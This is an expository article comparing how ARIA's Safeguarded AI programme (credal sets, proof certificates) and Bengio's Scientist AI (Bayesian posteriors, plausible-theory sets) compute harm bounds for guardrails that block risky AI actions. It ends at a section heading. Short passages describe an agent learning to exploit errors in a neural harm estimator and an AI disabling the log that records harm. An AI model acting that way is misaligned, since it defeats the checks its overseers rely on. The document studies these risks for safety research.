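# Credal sets in Safeguarded AI and Bayesian posteriors in Scientist AI as foundations for harm bounds

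## What are a credal set, a posterior and a harm bound?

A harm bound is a computed number meant to be at least as large as the true probability that an action will cause harm. Before an AI system acts, a program can compute the harm bound for the proposed action and block the action if the bound exceeds a threshold. Such a run-time check is called a guardrail. Nobody knows the true probability of harm, because it depends on how the world works, and several incompatible accounts of how the world works may fit everything observed so far. Computing a harm bound therefore requires choosing a way to represent this ignorance, and the Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI research programmes have chosen differently.

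Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), uses credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions, none of which is singled out as the right one. Scientist AI, developed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his non-profit organisation LawZero, uses a Bayesian posterior, a single probability distribution over competing theories.

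### Theories and their weights

A theory here is a probabilistic hypothesis about how the world produces observations and harm. It assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations, and to a given action in a given situation ending in harm.

Each theory starts with a prior, its probability before the data arrive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a long statement of the Scientist AI plan, proposes a prior that favours simplicity: the probability of a theory falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down in some chosen language. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. The likelihood of a theory is the probability it gave to the data that then came in. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they sum to one, which yields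 the posterior:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

When the observations are independent, the likelihood is a product with one factor per observation (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*). Small differences in fit therefore compound, and a theory that fits a typical observation slightly worse than its rival has a much lower likelihood after a few hundred observations.

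Suppose an AI system proposes an action and there are three theories about what the action would do. The theories have equal priors, and the likelihoods of the data under them are in the ratio 90:9:1.

| Theory | Harm probability | Prior | Relative likelihood | Posterior | Posterior × harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 1/3 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.01 | 1/3 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
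| C | 0.2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0020 |

The last column adds up to 0.0038. This is the posterior predictive probability of harm, the average of the theories' harm probabilities weighted by the posterior. The same average weighted by the prior was about 0.07, so the data reduced it roughly eighteenfold. More than half of the 0.0038 comes from theory C, which has only one per cent of the posterior.

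*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues for averaging as a guard against overconfidence. Ordinary training methods can settle on one explanation of the data even when another fits equally well. If the action is dangerous only under the neglected explanation, the prediction leaves out the danger. In the example, someone who adopted the best-fitting theory would report 0.001, while the average is nearly four times higher.

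### Chance, ignorance and Knightian uncertainty

Theory C's row contains two kinds of probability. The 0.2 is the chance of harm if C is true, so even a person certain of C would not know whether this particular action would end in harm. The 0.01 expresses uncertainty about which theory is right, which the data have not settled. The machine-learning literature calls the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. The paper *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package for handling uncertainty, attributes the first to randomness in the process and the second to the learner's lack of knowledge. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) explains that more data can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

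The posterior predictive merges the two. A single well-established theory with a harm probability of 0.0038 would give the same figure as the three theories, but further research on the action would then be pointless. In the three-theory case, a good experiment might move the figure close to 0.001 or 0.2.

Even so, the Bayesian treatment requires a numerical weight for each theory, and sometimes there are no grounds for choosing one. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where people know, by calculation or from past statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. A company that insures houses against fire faces risk in this sense. He used "uncertainty" for cases where people do not know the distribution, usually because the situation is too nearly unique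 for such a group to exist. A judgment about the first deployment of a new kind of AI system looks much more like a case of uncertainty.

Knight also noticed that people in the second position tend to state their opinion as a probability anyway, and Bayesians do much the same as a matter of policy when they set a prior. This can hide the difference between known odds and ignorance. In the example, the same prior of one third for each theory could mean that a fair lottery picked the true theory or that nobody had any idea which one was true.

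### Credal sets

A credal set distinguishes the two cases by leaving the weights unspecified. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual definition of a credal set as a closed and convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, and closed if it includes its boundary. Requiring convexity makes little difference here, because averaging two distributions never gives an event a probability outside the range between their two values.

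The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the credal set assigns it, and the upper probability is the largest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates them with an urn of ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Every member of the credal set assigns red a probability of 1/3. Blue and yellow each have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3.

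The upper probability of an event equals one minus the lower probability of its opposite, so an upper bound on the probability of harm is equivalent to a lower bound on the probability of no harm. The interval between an event's lower and upper probabilities holds less information than the credal set. In the urn, the probabilities of blue and yellow add up to 2/3 in every member of the set. Someone who wrote down only the two intervals would lose this fact and might suppose that both colours could be absent together.

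The standard way to update a credal set on new evidence is to discard any member under which the evidence had probability zero, then apply Bayes' rule to each remaining member separately. When the uncertainty is about theories, as Hofman and colleagues describe, this turns a set of priors into a set of posteriors.

How much the data narrow the range of harm probabilities depends heavily on how wide the initial set of priors was. Suppose someone declines to choose a single prior over the same three theories but accepts that each deserves a weight of at least 0.1. Before the data, the priors that meet this condition put the probability of harm anywhere from about 0.022 to 0.161. Updating each of them on the 90:9:1 evidence with Bayes' rule gives a much narrower interval, from about 0.0014 to 0.017, but its upper end is still more than four times the 0.0038 that came from equal priors.

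Without the floor, the set includes every prior, even those that put all their weight on one theory. Bayes' rule leaves a prior wholly on C unchanged, however poorly C fits the data relative to A, because the update compares theories within each prior and does not compare one prior with another. The updated set therefore still consists of all mixtures of the three theories, and the probability of harm still runs from 0.001 to 0.2, even though the evidence favoured A over C by ninety to one.

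One remedy is to use the data to select which theories enter the set. Löhr and colleagues divide each theory's likelihood by that of the best-fitting theory and keep those whose ratio reaches a chosen cut-off. In the example, the ratios are 1 for A, 0.1 for B and about 0.011 for C. A cut-off of 0.05 removes C and lowers the upper probability of harm to 0.01, while a cut-off of 0.01 keeps C and leaves it at 0.2. The choice of cut-off can therefore change the upper probability twentyfold.

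### World model, specification, verifier

Both programmes use probabilities within the same general design, which comes from the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). David Dalrymple, its lead author, was at ARIA, and its co-authors include Bengio. The paper describes a family of AI systems that carry a quantitative safety guarantee. Each system needs three components.

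The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. Formally, it is a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The set may contain a single distribution or be a credal set. Dalrymple and colleagues see sets as particularly useful for modelling people, because a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect may be impossible. The designers can instead list a range of behaviours for each person and require the guarantee to hold for all of them.

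The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Formally, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the rule the AI system uses to choose actions) and a world model. That number might be the probability that no one is harmed. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the vehicle's other components, the road layout, the weather and other road users. The specification could be a set of driving rules ranked by priority.

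The verifier is the procedure that computes or bounds this number, and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Ad hoc testing is near the bottom. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure is no greater than the number it returns. In the strongest cases, it also produces a certificate, a proof that a simple program can check, showing that the system meets its specification under the given world model.

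A harm bound with the level 9 property is valid, meaning that the true probability of harm does not exceed it. A correct proof does not guarantee validity in the real world, because the proof concerns the world model, and a flawless derivation from a wrong model can give a number that is far too low. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple correction. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, a proof that covers a thousand steps supports a confidence of only about 37 per cent.

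If a credal set contains the true distribution, the upper probability of harm is a valid bound, because it is the largest probability of harm that any member of the set gives. Statisticians also call the sets themselves valid. For example, *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) treats a credal set as valid when it contains the true distribution with high probability.

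The number 1 is a valid harm bound for every action, but a guardrail that used it would block everything. A useful bound must also be tight, meaning only slightly above the true probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues note that their bounds are valid only with a certain probability, and that raising this probability generally makes them less tight.

The three theories illustrate the conflict. If A is true, the real probability of harm is 0.001. The posterior predictive of 0.0038 is then a valid and fairly tight bound, while the upper probability of 0.2 is valid but two hundred times too high. The upper probability is also valid if B or C is true, but the posterior predictive is invalid in both cases, and under C it is too low by a factor of more than fifty. Under the posterior, the probability that B or C is true is one in ten.

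If the posterior weights are right, the average still correctly forecasts that about 38 of ten thousand actions in the same position will cause harm, and no other single number forecasts that total. But this defence depends on the weights, which depend on the prior, and it applies to a long run of actions, when the worry may be about a single action with catastrophic consequences. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people who hold different theories, one of which is correct, although nobody knows which. The members can pool their estimates by voting, or the committee can defer to whichever member is most alarmed. Only deference guarantees that the committee's estimate of harm is at least as high as the correct member's, but it also lets any member with an extreme theory veto an action.

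Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI differ on which number a guardrail should compare with the threshold, and the choice affects what an AI system may do. With a threshold of 0.01, the guardrail in the example allows the action if it uses the posterior predictive probability but blocks it if it uses the upper probability.

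## How does Safeguarded AI use sets of probabilities?

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 based on a programme thesis, a document in which one of the agency's directors explains what it should fund and why. That thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), begins with the limits of the usual safety tests. Evaluators put a finite list of questions to an AI model, or skilled users try to provoke unsafe answers, and the developer releases the model if few enough of its answers are unsafe. These tests can prove that a model has a problem, but they reveal little about how it would answer questions that nobody asked. Dalrymple would prefer a guarantee that the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p per cent for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones.

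He calls the system that would enforce this guarantee a gatekeeper. AI models would help human experts write a world model and a safety specification, and humans would audit both. Other AI models would train a controller and search for a proof that it meets the specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof before the controller was used. The unsafe outcome has an ordinary probability under each starting condition, but nobody has to estimate how likely the conditions are, because the guarantee covers all of them. The world model therefore needs a way to combine probabilities with possibilities that have no probability assigned to them.

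### Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty together

Dalrymple asks for a framework that combines Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty "within one monad". He equates Knightian uncertainty with what computer scientists call nondeterminism, in which a step has several possible results without assigned probabilities.

His reason, given in an appendix under the heading "Epistemic conservatism", is that some spaces of possibilities come with no probability distribution, or even a natural way to spread probability evenly. Suppose an engineer knows only that a pipe leaks between 1 and 10 litres an hour. Spreading probability evenly over the rate gives a 56 per cent chance that the leak exceeds 5 litres an hour, while spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the rate gives 30 per cent. The engineer knows nothing that would justify choosing one method over the other.

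Dalrymple objects to probabilities that have no basis in the structure of the problem, but he does sometimes use a single number. In a footnote, he puts the chance that mainstream AI development ends in an accident at 50 per cent. He warns that even a list of two outcomes has no natural measure, because weighting them equally presupposes that they are interchangeable. He therefore defines the distance between outcomes as the difference in their value, and picks the distribution whose greatest distance from any other distribution is as small as possible.

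ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (April 2024), a call for research proposals, then made the idea a requirement. A world model should define a class of probabilistic models, and a system counts as correct only if the probability of harm from deploying it stays within society's risk limit "for all models in the class", so the upper probability of harm must be within the limit. ARIA calls credal sets an "elegant baseline" for combining probability with nondeterminism, which leaves researchers free to propose something richer.

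### What a monad does

A monad is a construction from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose. Programming language researchers use monads to describe computations whose results are uncertain. Such a monad specifies how to represent an uncertain result over any set of outcomes. It also includes a rule for chaining uncertain steps and treats a definite outcome as a special case.

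With ordinary probability, the uncertain result is a distribution, and the chaining rule is the law of total probability. If it rains with probability 0.3, and a road floods with probability 0.1 in rain and never otherwise, the road floods with probability 0.03. With pure nondeterminism, the uncertain result is a set of possible outcomes, and chaining steps gives the set of all outcomes they can reach.

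The convex powerset monad combines the two and represents uncertain results as credal sets. To chain two steps, one picks a distribution from the first step's credal set. For each outcome of that step, one then picks a distribution from the credal set that applies after it, and averages these using the first distribution's weights. The chained credal set contains every distribution that such picks can produce. For example, if the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.4, the probability of a flood given rain is between 0.05 and 0.2, and floods happen only when it rains, then the probability of a flood is between 0.01 and 0.08. A modeller can therefore combine known and unknown odds in the same model using a single rule.

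Dalrymple cites the convex powerset monad as one example of what he wants, along with two closely related structures. One is a monad by the computer scientists Matteo Mio, Ralph Sarkis and Valeria Vignudelli. The other is the "homogeneous ultracontribution" of Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making under Knightian uncertainty. According to Dalrymple, Kosoy and Appel were motivated by AI safety and independently discovered much the same structure as Mio and his co-authors. He asks whether someone could unify the two structures.

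The thesis takes this representation of uncertainty from infra-Bayesianism but does not adopt its theory of learning. Dalrymple expects AI models to help with ordinary Bayesian updating, for instance by approximating posteriors or learning a fast approximation to the likelihood. ARIA did fund Kosoy's project *Learning-Theoretic AI Safety*, which is listed as closed on ARIA's web page *Funded projects*.

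### Models that give no answer

Both relatives also allow for partiality, which occurs when a computation never finishes or a model otherwise gives no result. They represent it with subprobability distributions, whose probabilities may add up to less than one. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.001 to harm and 0.989 to no harm, which leaves 0.01 unassigned. If the gap means the controller might freeze and never act, it may be harmless. If it means the system might enter a situation the model does not describe, a cautious harm bound must include the gap, which raises the bound from 0.001 to 0.011.

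Whenever these sets contain a distribution, they also contain every version of it that moves some probability from definite outcomes to "no result". This property leaves the largest probability of harm unchanged, but it reduces the smallest probability of every outcome to zero. A proof about such a set could show that a treatment kills a patient with probability at most 0.001, but not that it cures the patient with probability at least 0.9. The cautious reading of the gap cannot be used either, because the gap can be as large as one. ARIA's call invites work on convex sets of subprobability distributions in general, so it leaves open whether the sets must have this property.

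### Harm compared with doing nothing

In the thesis, Dalrymple gives an example of a specification that a gatekeeper might enforce. It requires that

P(someone is harmed under the AI controller and would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000

To evaluate this, one draws a complete set of background conditions, such as the weather, equipment faults and other people's behaviour. One then runs the world model twice under those conditions, once with the AI controller and once with an AI that does nothing. The draw counts against the controller if someone is harmed in the first run but not in the second.

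Suppose a patient is harmed in 3 of every 10,000 draws if the AI does nothing, and in 2 of every 10,000 if it acts. If those 2 draws are among the 3, the AI causes no harm that inaction would have avoided, so it scores zero and passes. If neither is among the 3, the AI scores 2 in 10,000 and fails, even though it has made the patient safer overall. The two frequencies of harm are compatible with any score from 0 to 2 in 10,000, so they can't determine whether the AI passes. The world model therefore has to describe what would happen in the same conditions under both courses of action.

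The comparison also depends on what doing nothing means. If an AI already runs a power grid, suddenly doing nothing might cause a blackout that harms many people. Any harm the AI did to those same people by acting would then not count against it.

### What a certificate proves

The gatekeeper needs a proof that the controller meets such a specification. Dalrymple wants to use powerful AI systems to find the proof without having to trust those systems. This is possible if they supply the proof as a certificate that can be checked, because checking a proof can be far easier than finding one, just as multiplying two large numbers is easier than recovering them from their product.

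The claims Dalrymple has in mind follow a common pattern. For every value of some unknown parameters, if a given condition holds at one time, then the probability of a given event at a later time lies between two stated bounds. The probability represents known odds, while the words "for every" represent Knightian uncertainty, because the proof has to work for all values of the parameters without assigning them weights.

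An interval Markov model is a simple example of a world model that permits such claims. The system moves from state to state in steps, and the modeller gives a range for the probability of each move. A power grid, for instance, might be normal, strained or blacked out. An earlier calculation found that the highest probability of a blackout within one step is 0.001 from the normal state and 0.05 from the strained state. The task is to bound the probability of a blackout within two steps, starting from the normal state.

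It helps to imagine an adversary who picks the most harmful probabilities that the ranges allow.

| State after the first step | Permitted probability | Adversary's choice | Highest blackout probability from there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.919 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Strained | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.080 | 0.05 | 0.0040 |
| Blackout | 0 to 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0010 |

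The lower ends of the ranges add up to 0.91, which leaves the adversary 0.09 to distribute. The adversary first raises the probability of a blackout to its limit of 0.001, then the probability of strain to its limit of 0.08, and must give the remaining 0.019 to the normal state. The contributions add up to an upper probability of about 0.0059. Two thirds of this comes from the strained state, so better data on strain would tighten the bound most. If engineers could show that the probability of strain is at most 0.04, the bound would fall to about 0.0040.

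A certificate for this model could list the highest blackout probability for each state and number of remaining steps. The checker would confirm that no permitted choice by the adversary leads to a higher probability than the one listed. Continuous states, such as voltages, cannot all be listed, so the certificate has to use a function instead. Barrier certificates and reach-avoid supermartingales, which are among the candidates Dalrymple mentions, are functions of this kind. Typically, the function is never negative and is at least 1 in every state where harm has occurred. If its expected value cannot rise at any step, whatever the adversary does, the probability of ever reaching harm is at most the function's value at the start.

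### Why order matters

In the grid calculation, the adversary picks the probabilities for the second step after seeing where the first step led. Giving the adversary this information can greatly change a harm bound.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, an adversary picks heads or tails, and harm occurs if the two match. If the adversary has to pick before the toss, the probability of harm is 1/2 however it picks, even at random, so the upper probability of harm is also 1/2. If the adversary sees how the coin lands before picking, it can match the coin with any probability from 0 to 1, so the upper probability of harm is 1.

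In a computer program, the two cases would be the same two lines in opposite orders. Ordinary probability is commutative, so swapping two independent lines makes no difference, but under the convex powerset monad it can, because the chaining rule lets each new choice depend on everything that has already happened. This is awkward for a large world model whose parts run side by side. If one team models the weather and another models demand for electricity, the harm bound may depend on which part comes first in the program, even though neither has a natural claim to that position.

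Dalrymple calls the lack of commutativity very inconvenient. At the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, participants asked whether naming variables could restore commutativity. In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) worked out a solution based on naming. Sam Staton leads one of the theory projects that ARIA funds.

They use programs that output red, green or blue to illustrate the problem. A program tosses a fair coin and draws a yes-or-no answer from an urn whose contents are unknown. It outputs red if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, it outputs green after heads and blue after tails. Depending on the urn's contents, red is certain, green and blue each have a probability of one half, or the output follows a mixture of these two probability distributions. If the program instead uses one urn after heads and a different urn after tails, other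 distributions become possible. For example, if the first urn contains only yes answers and the second only no answers, red and blue each have a probability of one half.

Liell-Cock and Staton prove that these programs are indistinguishable in a language without names if two ordinary rules hold. One rule lets a programmer swap independent lines and delete unused ones. The other lets a programmer take a line that appears in both branches of an if-statement and put it before the if-statement instead. The problem arises when the draw from the urn is moved into both branches, because nothing then records whether the branches share an urn.

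Their solution is to give each Knightian choice a name. A program is then a table with one row for each way of settling the named choices, and each row holds an ordinary probability distribution. Mixing the rows recovers the credal set. In the coin game, an adversary who cannot see the coin has one named choice, and the probability of a match is 1/2 in both rows. An adversary who sees the coin has one named choice for heads and another for tails, so the table has four rows. The probabilities of a match are 1, 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and mixing the rows gives the whole range from 0 to 1. The order of the lines no longer matters, because the names record what the adversary can respond to. A graded monad tracks the names each computation uses, which prevents separately written programs from accidentally sharing names when programmers combine them.

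Liell-Cock and Staton also prove that composing programs in this way never gives a larger credal set than the convex powerset monad does, and sometimes gives a smaller one, so harm bounds can be tighter but never looser. The bounds are valid only if the named choices in the model match the real ones. For example, if a controller randomises its security patrols and an attacker can watch them, a modeller who gives the attacker a single named choice, as if the patrols were invisible, will get a bound that is too low. A proof checker cannot catch this mistake, because the mistake is in the world model.

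A similar issue arises when a probability is unknown but fixed. Suppose that harm occurs if a machine works on Monday and fails on Tuesday, and that it fails with the same unknown probability p each day. The probability of harm is p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. An interval Markov model lets the adversary choose a new p each day, so it gives an upper probability of 1, which is a valid but very loose bound.

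### Changes to the programme since 2024

The thesis originally called for the machine-learning researchers to produce sound bounds backed by proofs. In August 2024, a revised version of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) also allowed estimates guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, if the method included adversarial training. For example, neural networks could estimate probabilities within the world model while a search looked for the worst values of the nondeterministic variables. Such a search may miss the worst case, so the resulting estimate could be too low. The revision also mentions AI models that conjecture a distribution over mathematical models from data, and cites work by Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung on sets of probabilities whose members carry weights. The programme's plans therefore allowed hypotheses to be weighted as well as treated alike.

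ARIA planned to award £18 million to a single organisation for the machine-learning work, but it stopped the selection in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities without a dedicated team, and that ARIA would probably have found no team worth funding. ARIA moved the money to its mathematical toolkit and widened its purpose from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

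Nora Ammann later succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and he became a technical adviser. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications such as energy and supply chains and turned to cybersecurity, according to its mid-2026 programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*.

The new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), still aims for a framework for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty and keeps the upper bound on harm relative to doing nothing. Ammann does not mention monads or credal sets, but she refers readers to the 2024 theory call for details and lists the move from probabilistic to "imprecise probabilistic models" as one way to extend what formal methods can cover.

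ARIA has since opened a rolling call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team will attack. Many security properties require that no input can make a program do something, such as reveal a secret key. Proving them means covering every case but usually involves no probabilities. The cybersecurity work can therefore succeed without showing that anyone can build a credal set for a power grid or a hospital and compute a useful harm bound from it. Ammann still hopes to reach such systems as the tools mature. For fields such as climate science and epidemiology, where the causes are uncertain, she suggests verification may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness.

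## How does Scientist AI get a worst-case bound from one posterior?

A Safeguarded AI certificate covers every model in a set that the designers specify. Scientist AI instead uses a posterior over theories to decide which theories a worst-case search has to cover. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* described the idea in February 2024. If an AI system could keep track of every hypothesis that is plausible given the data, it could refuse any action that would cause major harm under at least one of them. The correct hypothesis would be among the plausible ones, so the system would never take an action that causes major harm under that hypothesis.

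To apply this rule, the system would look for a hypothesis whose posterior, multiplied by the probability of harm under it, exceeds a threshold. Bengio thought a good heuristic search might be enough, but he preferred a mathematical proof that no such hypothesis exists, which he described as Dalrymple's approach. He saw overlooking a plausible hypothesis as the serious danger, because the system could then confidently classify a harmful action as safe. Treating a wrong hypothesis as plausible worried him less, since it would only make the system too cautious.

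Bengio and colleagues proved theorems based on this idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, July 2025). They assume a countable list of theories that includes the true one, and the results can fail if the true theory has zero prior probability. Harm is a yes-or-no event, and each theory gives it a probability in every context, meaning a situation together with a proposed action. Theories can also differ over what counts as harm, so if a developer's description of harm is ambiguous, a worst-case search can cover both strict and loose readings.

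### Independent data

In the easier case, every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution, as when a laboratory repeats an experiment. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior of the true theory then tends to 1, so from some point onwards it is higher than that of any other theory.

The proof relies on a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. Doob proved that if the true theory is drawn at random from the prior, the posterior converges on it with probability one. Any theory with a positive prior has a positive probability of being drawn. If convergence failed with positive probability when that theory was true, it would also fail with positive probability overall, which Doob's theorem rules out.

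The bound comes from a single cautious theory, the one that maximises

P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action)

Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the probability of harm under the cautious theory is at least as high as the true probability of harm. This is because the cautious theory has the largest product of posterior and harm probability, while its posterior is no larger than the true theory's.

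In the three-theory example, theory C has the largest product, so it is the cautious theory and the bound is 0.2. Suppose A is true and the laboratory collects the same amount of evidence again, so the likelihoods are in the ratio 8,100:81:1. The posterior of C falls to about 0.0001, A now has the largest product, and the bound drops to 0.001, the true probability of harm.

But nobody can tell from the data whether the true theory has the highest posterior yet. If B were true and an unlucky sample had produced the same evidence, the bound would still be 0.001, ten times too low. The theorem guarantees only that enough further data would correct the mistake.

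The more closely the rival theories resemble the truth, the more data is needed. Suppose that a coin is fair and a rival theory gives heads a probability of 0.6. The ratio of the true theory's posterior to the rival's typically takes about 340 tosses to grow by a factor of a thousand. If the rival gives heads a probability of 0.501, it takes about 3.5 million. Bengio and colleagues do not calculate a sample size, but they note that further assumptions about the theories would allow an estimate of how fast the posterior converges.

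The result also requires any two theories to differ in the observations they predict. This excludes the important case where two theories agree about every observation the laboratory can make and differ only over whether some untried action kills people. More data of the same kind could never separate them.

### Data that depend on the past

An AI agent's observations are not independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees later. A theory must therefore assign probabilities to whole sequences of observations, and the posterior probability of the true theory may never approach 1. Bengio and colleagues prove the weaker but still useful result that this posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below the theory's prior probability.

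They work with the inverse of the truth's posterior, called W here. If the truth has a posterior of 0.1, W is 10, so a high W means that the data have been misleading. By Bayes' rule, each new observation changes W as follows:

new W = old W × P(observation, averaged over theories) / P(observation | truth)

The average is weighted by the current posterior. The expected value of the new W is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by the true probability of the observation that leads to it. The true probability cancels the denominator, leaving the old W multiplied by a sum of averaged probabilities. This sum is at most 1, so the expected value of the new W is no higher than the old W.

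For example, suppose a coin is fair, and the only rival to the fair-coin theory gives heads a probability of 0.8. If both theories have a posterior of one half, W is 2. Heads has an averaged probability of 0.65 and raises W to 2.6, while tails has an averaged probability of 0.35 and lowers W to 1.4. Because the coin is fair, the expected value of W after the toss is still 2.

W is a supermartingale, meaning that it never rises in expectation. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 5 per cent chance of rising twentyfold at some point, an investor could make money on average by buying the stock and waiting for that rise to sell. An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 makes this precise. For any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.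 So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth never falls below δ times its prior.

This holds simultaneously at all times from the first observation onwards, so a guardrail can use it at every step without waiting for the sample to reach some unknown size.

The limit is also close to the best possible. Suppose the truth has a prior of 0.01 and gives the first observation a probability of 0.05, and its only rival gives it a probability of 1. If that observation occurs and the two theories agree about everything afterwards, the truth's posterior stays at about 0.0005 forever, which is 0.05 times its prior. This happens with a probability of 0.05, the maximum under the limit.

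A first harm bound follows directly. The truth's harm probability equals its product of posterior and harm probability, divided by its posterior. Its product cannot exceed the largest product of any theory, and its posterior is probably at least δ times its prior. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ largest product / (δ × prior of the truth)

In the three-theory example, the largest product is 0.002 and each prior is 1/3, so the bound is 0.12 when δ is 0.05. Bengio and colleagues call this the weak bound because dividing by a small prior can make it useless. If the true theory had a prior of one in ten thousand, the same calculation would give 400, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

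### The plausible set

Bengio and colleagues get a stronger bound by using the highest harm probability among a set of plausible theories. To choose the set, they rank the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keep a running total of the posteriors. A theory is in the set if its posterior is at least α times the running total, which includes its own posterior. The parameter α is between 0 and 1, and a smaller α includes more theories.

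| Theory | Posterior | Running total | Posterior ÷ running total | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.2 |

For any α above zero, the plausible set is finite even if the list of theories is infinite, because each new member increases the running total by at least a fixed proportion and the total cannot exceed 1. For example, if the top theory has a posterior of 0.90 and α is 0.016, the set has at most seven members.

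The main theorem, Proposition 4.5, requires α to be less than δ times the prior of the truth. Under this condition, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest harm probability in the plausible set. The result about W implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth always stays at or above δ times its prior, and therefore above α. In that case the truth always qualifies for the set, because the running total is never more than 1.

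The result applies to the three theories as follows:

- If δ is 0.05, α must be less than 0.0167. With α at 0.016, the plausible set contains A and B, and the bound is 0.01. The weak bound was 0.12.
- If δ is 0.02, α must be less than 0.0067. With α at 0.006, C enters the set and the bound rises to 0.2. The weak bound is now 0.3.

A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would therefore allow the action in the first case and block it in the second, although the theories and the data are the same. The decision switches at δ = 0.03, below which C is included for every permitted α.

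The number δ is the probability that the true process ever produces data misleading enough to push the truth out of the set. This differs from the posterior probability that the truth is already outside the set, given the data at hand. When the set contains only A and B, that posterior probability is 0.01, because C has one per cent of the weight.

The theorem covers every context, so it still holds if the agent proposing actions looks for ones on which the theories disagree. As long as the truth is in the set, no proposal can have a true harm probability above the bound. This protection requires calculating the bound exactly. Bengio and colleagues warn that if a neural network estimates the bound, the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

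### Choosing α

Löhr and colleagues' likelihood cut-off also removed badly fitting theories, but its value was a free choice. In Proposition 4.5, α depends on a stated failure probability. But it also depends on the prior of the true theory, which nobody knows unless all the theories have the same prior, so a designer has to assume a lower limit for it.

Under a prior that halves with every extra bit, this means assuming a maximum length for the true theory. If the true theory takes 20 bits to write down, its prior is about one in a million, and a δ of 0.05 requires an α below about 0.00000005. A realistic theory of the world would take far more than 20 bits, and each additional bit halves the largest permitted α.

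With α so small, the plausible set will contain many theories that wrongly predict harm from harmless actions. Consider a theory identical to a successful one except for an added claim that some untried action is deadly. If the claim takes ten bits to state, the modified theory starts with about a thousandth of the original's prior. Both theories assign the same probability to everything observed while the action remains untried, so the ratio between their posteriors stays the same however much data comes in. The modified theory therefore remains in the plausible set for any α well below a thousandth, and the guardrail blocks the action.

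Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories can remain consistent with any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent. Demonstrating an untried action would refute a theory that wrongly predicts harm from it, but someone would first have to judge the action safe enough to demonstrate.

Keeping theories that the data cannot separate also has an advantage. Suppose an AI system learns about harm from an automatic log. Under the true theory, the log shows the harm that has occurred, while under a rival theory, harm means whatever the log records. The two theories agree as long as the log works, so the ratio between their posteriors stays at its starting value. If someone disables the log, the new entries fit the rival better, and the true theory loses posterior weight when it matters most.

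Bengio and colleagues show that the probability that both theories stay in the plausible set until the log first fails approaches 1 as α shrinks. If the true theory counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can therefore block the first attempt. It has to work the first time, because after a successful attempt the data no longer come from the true theory.

### The exploding bandit

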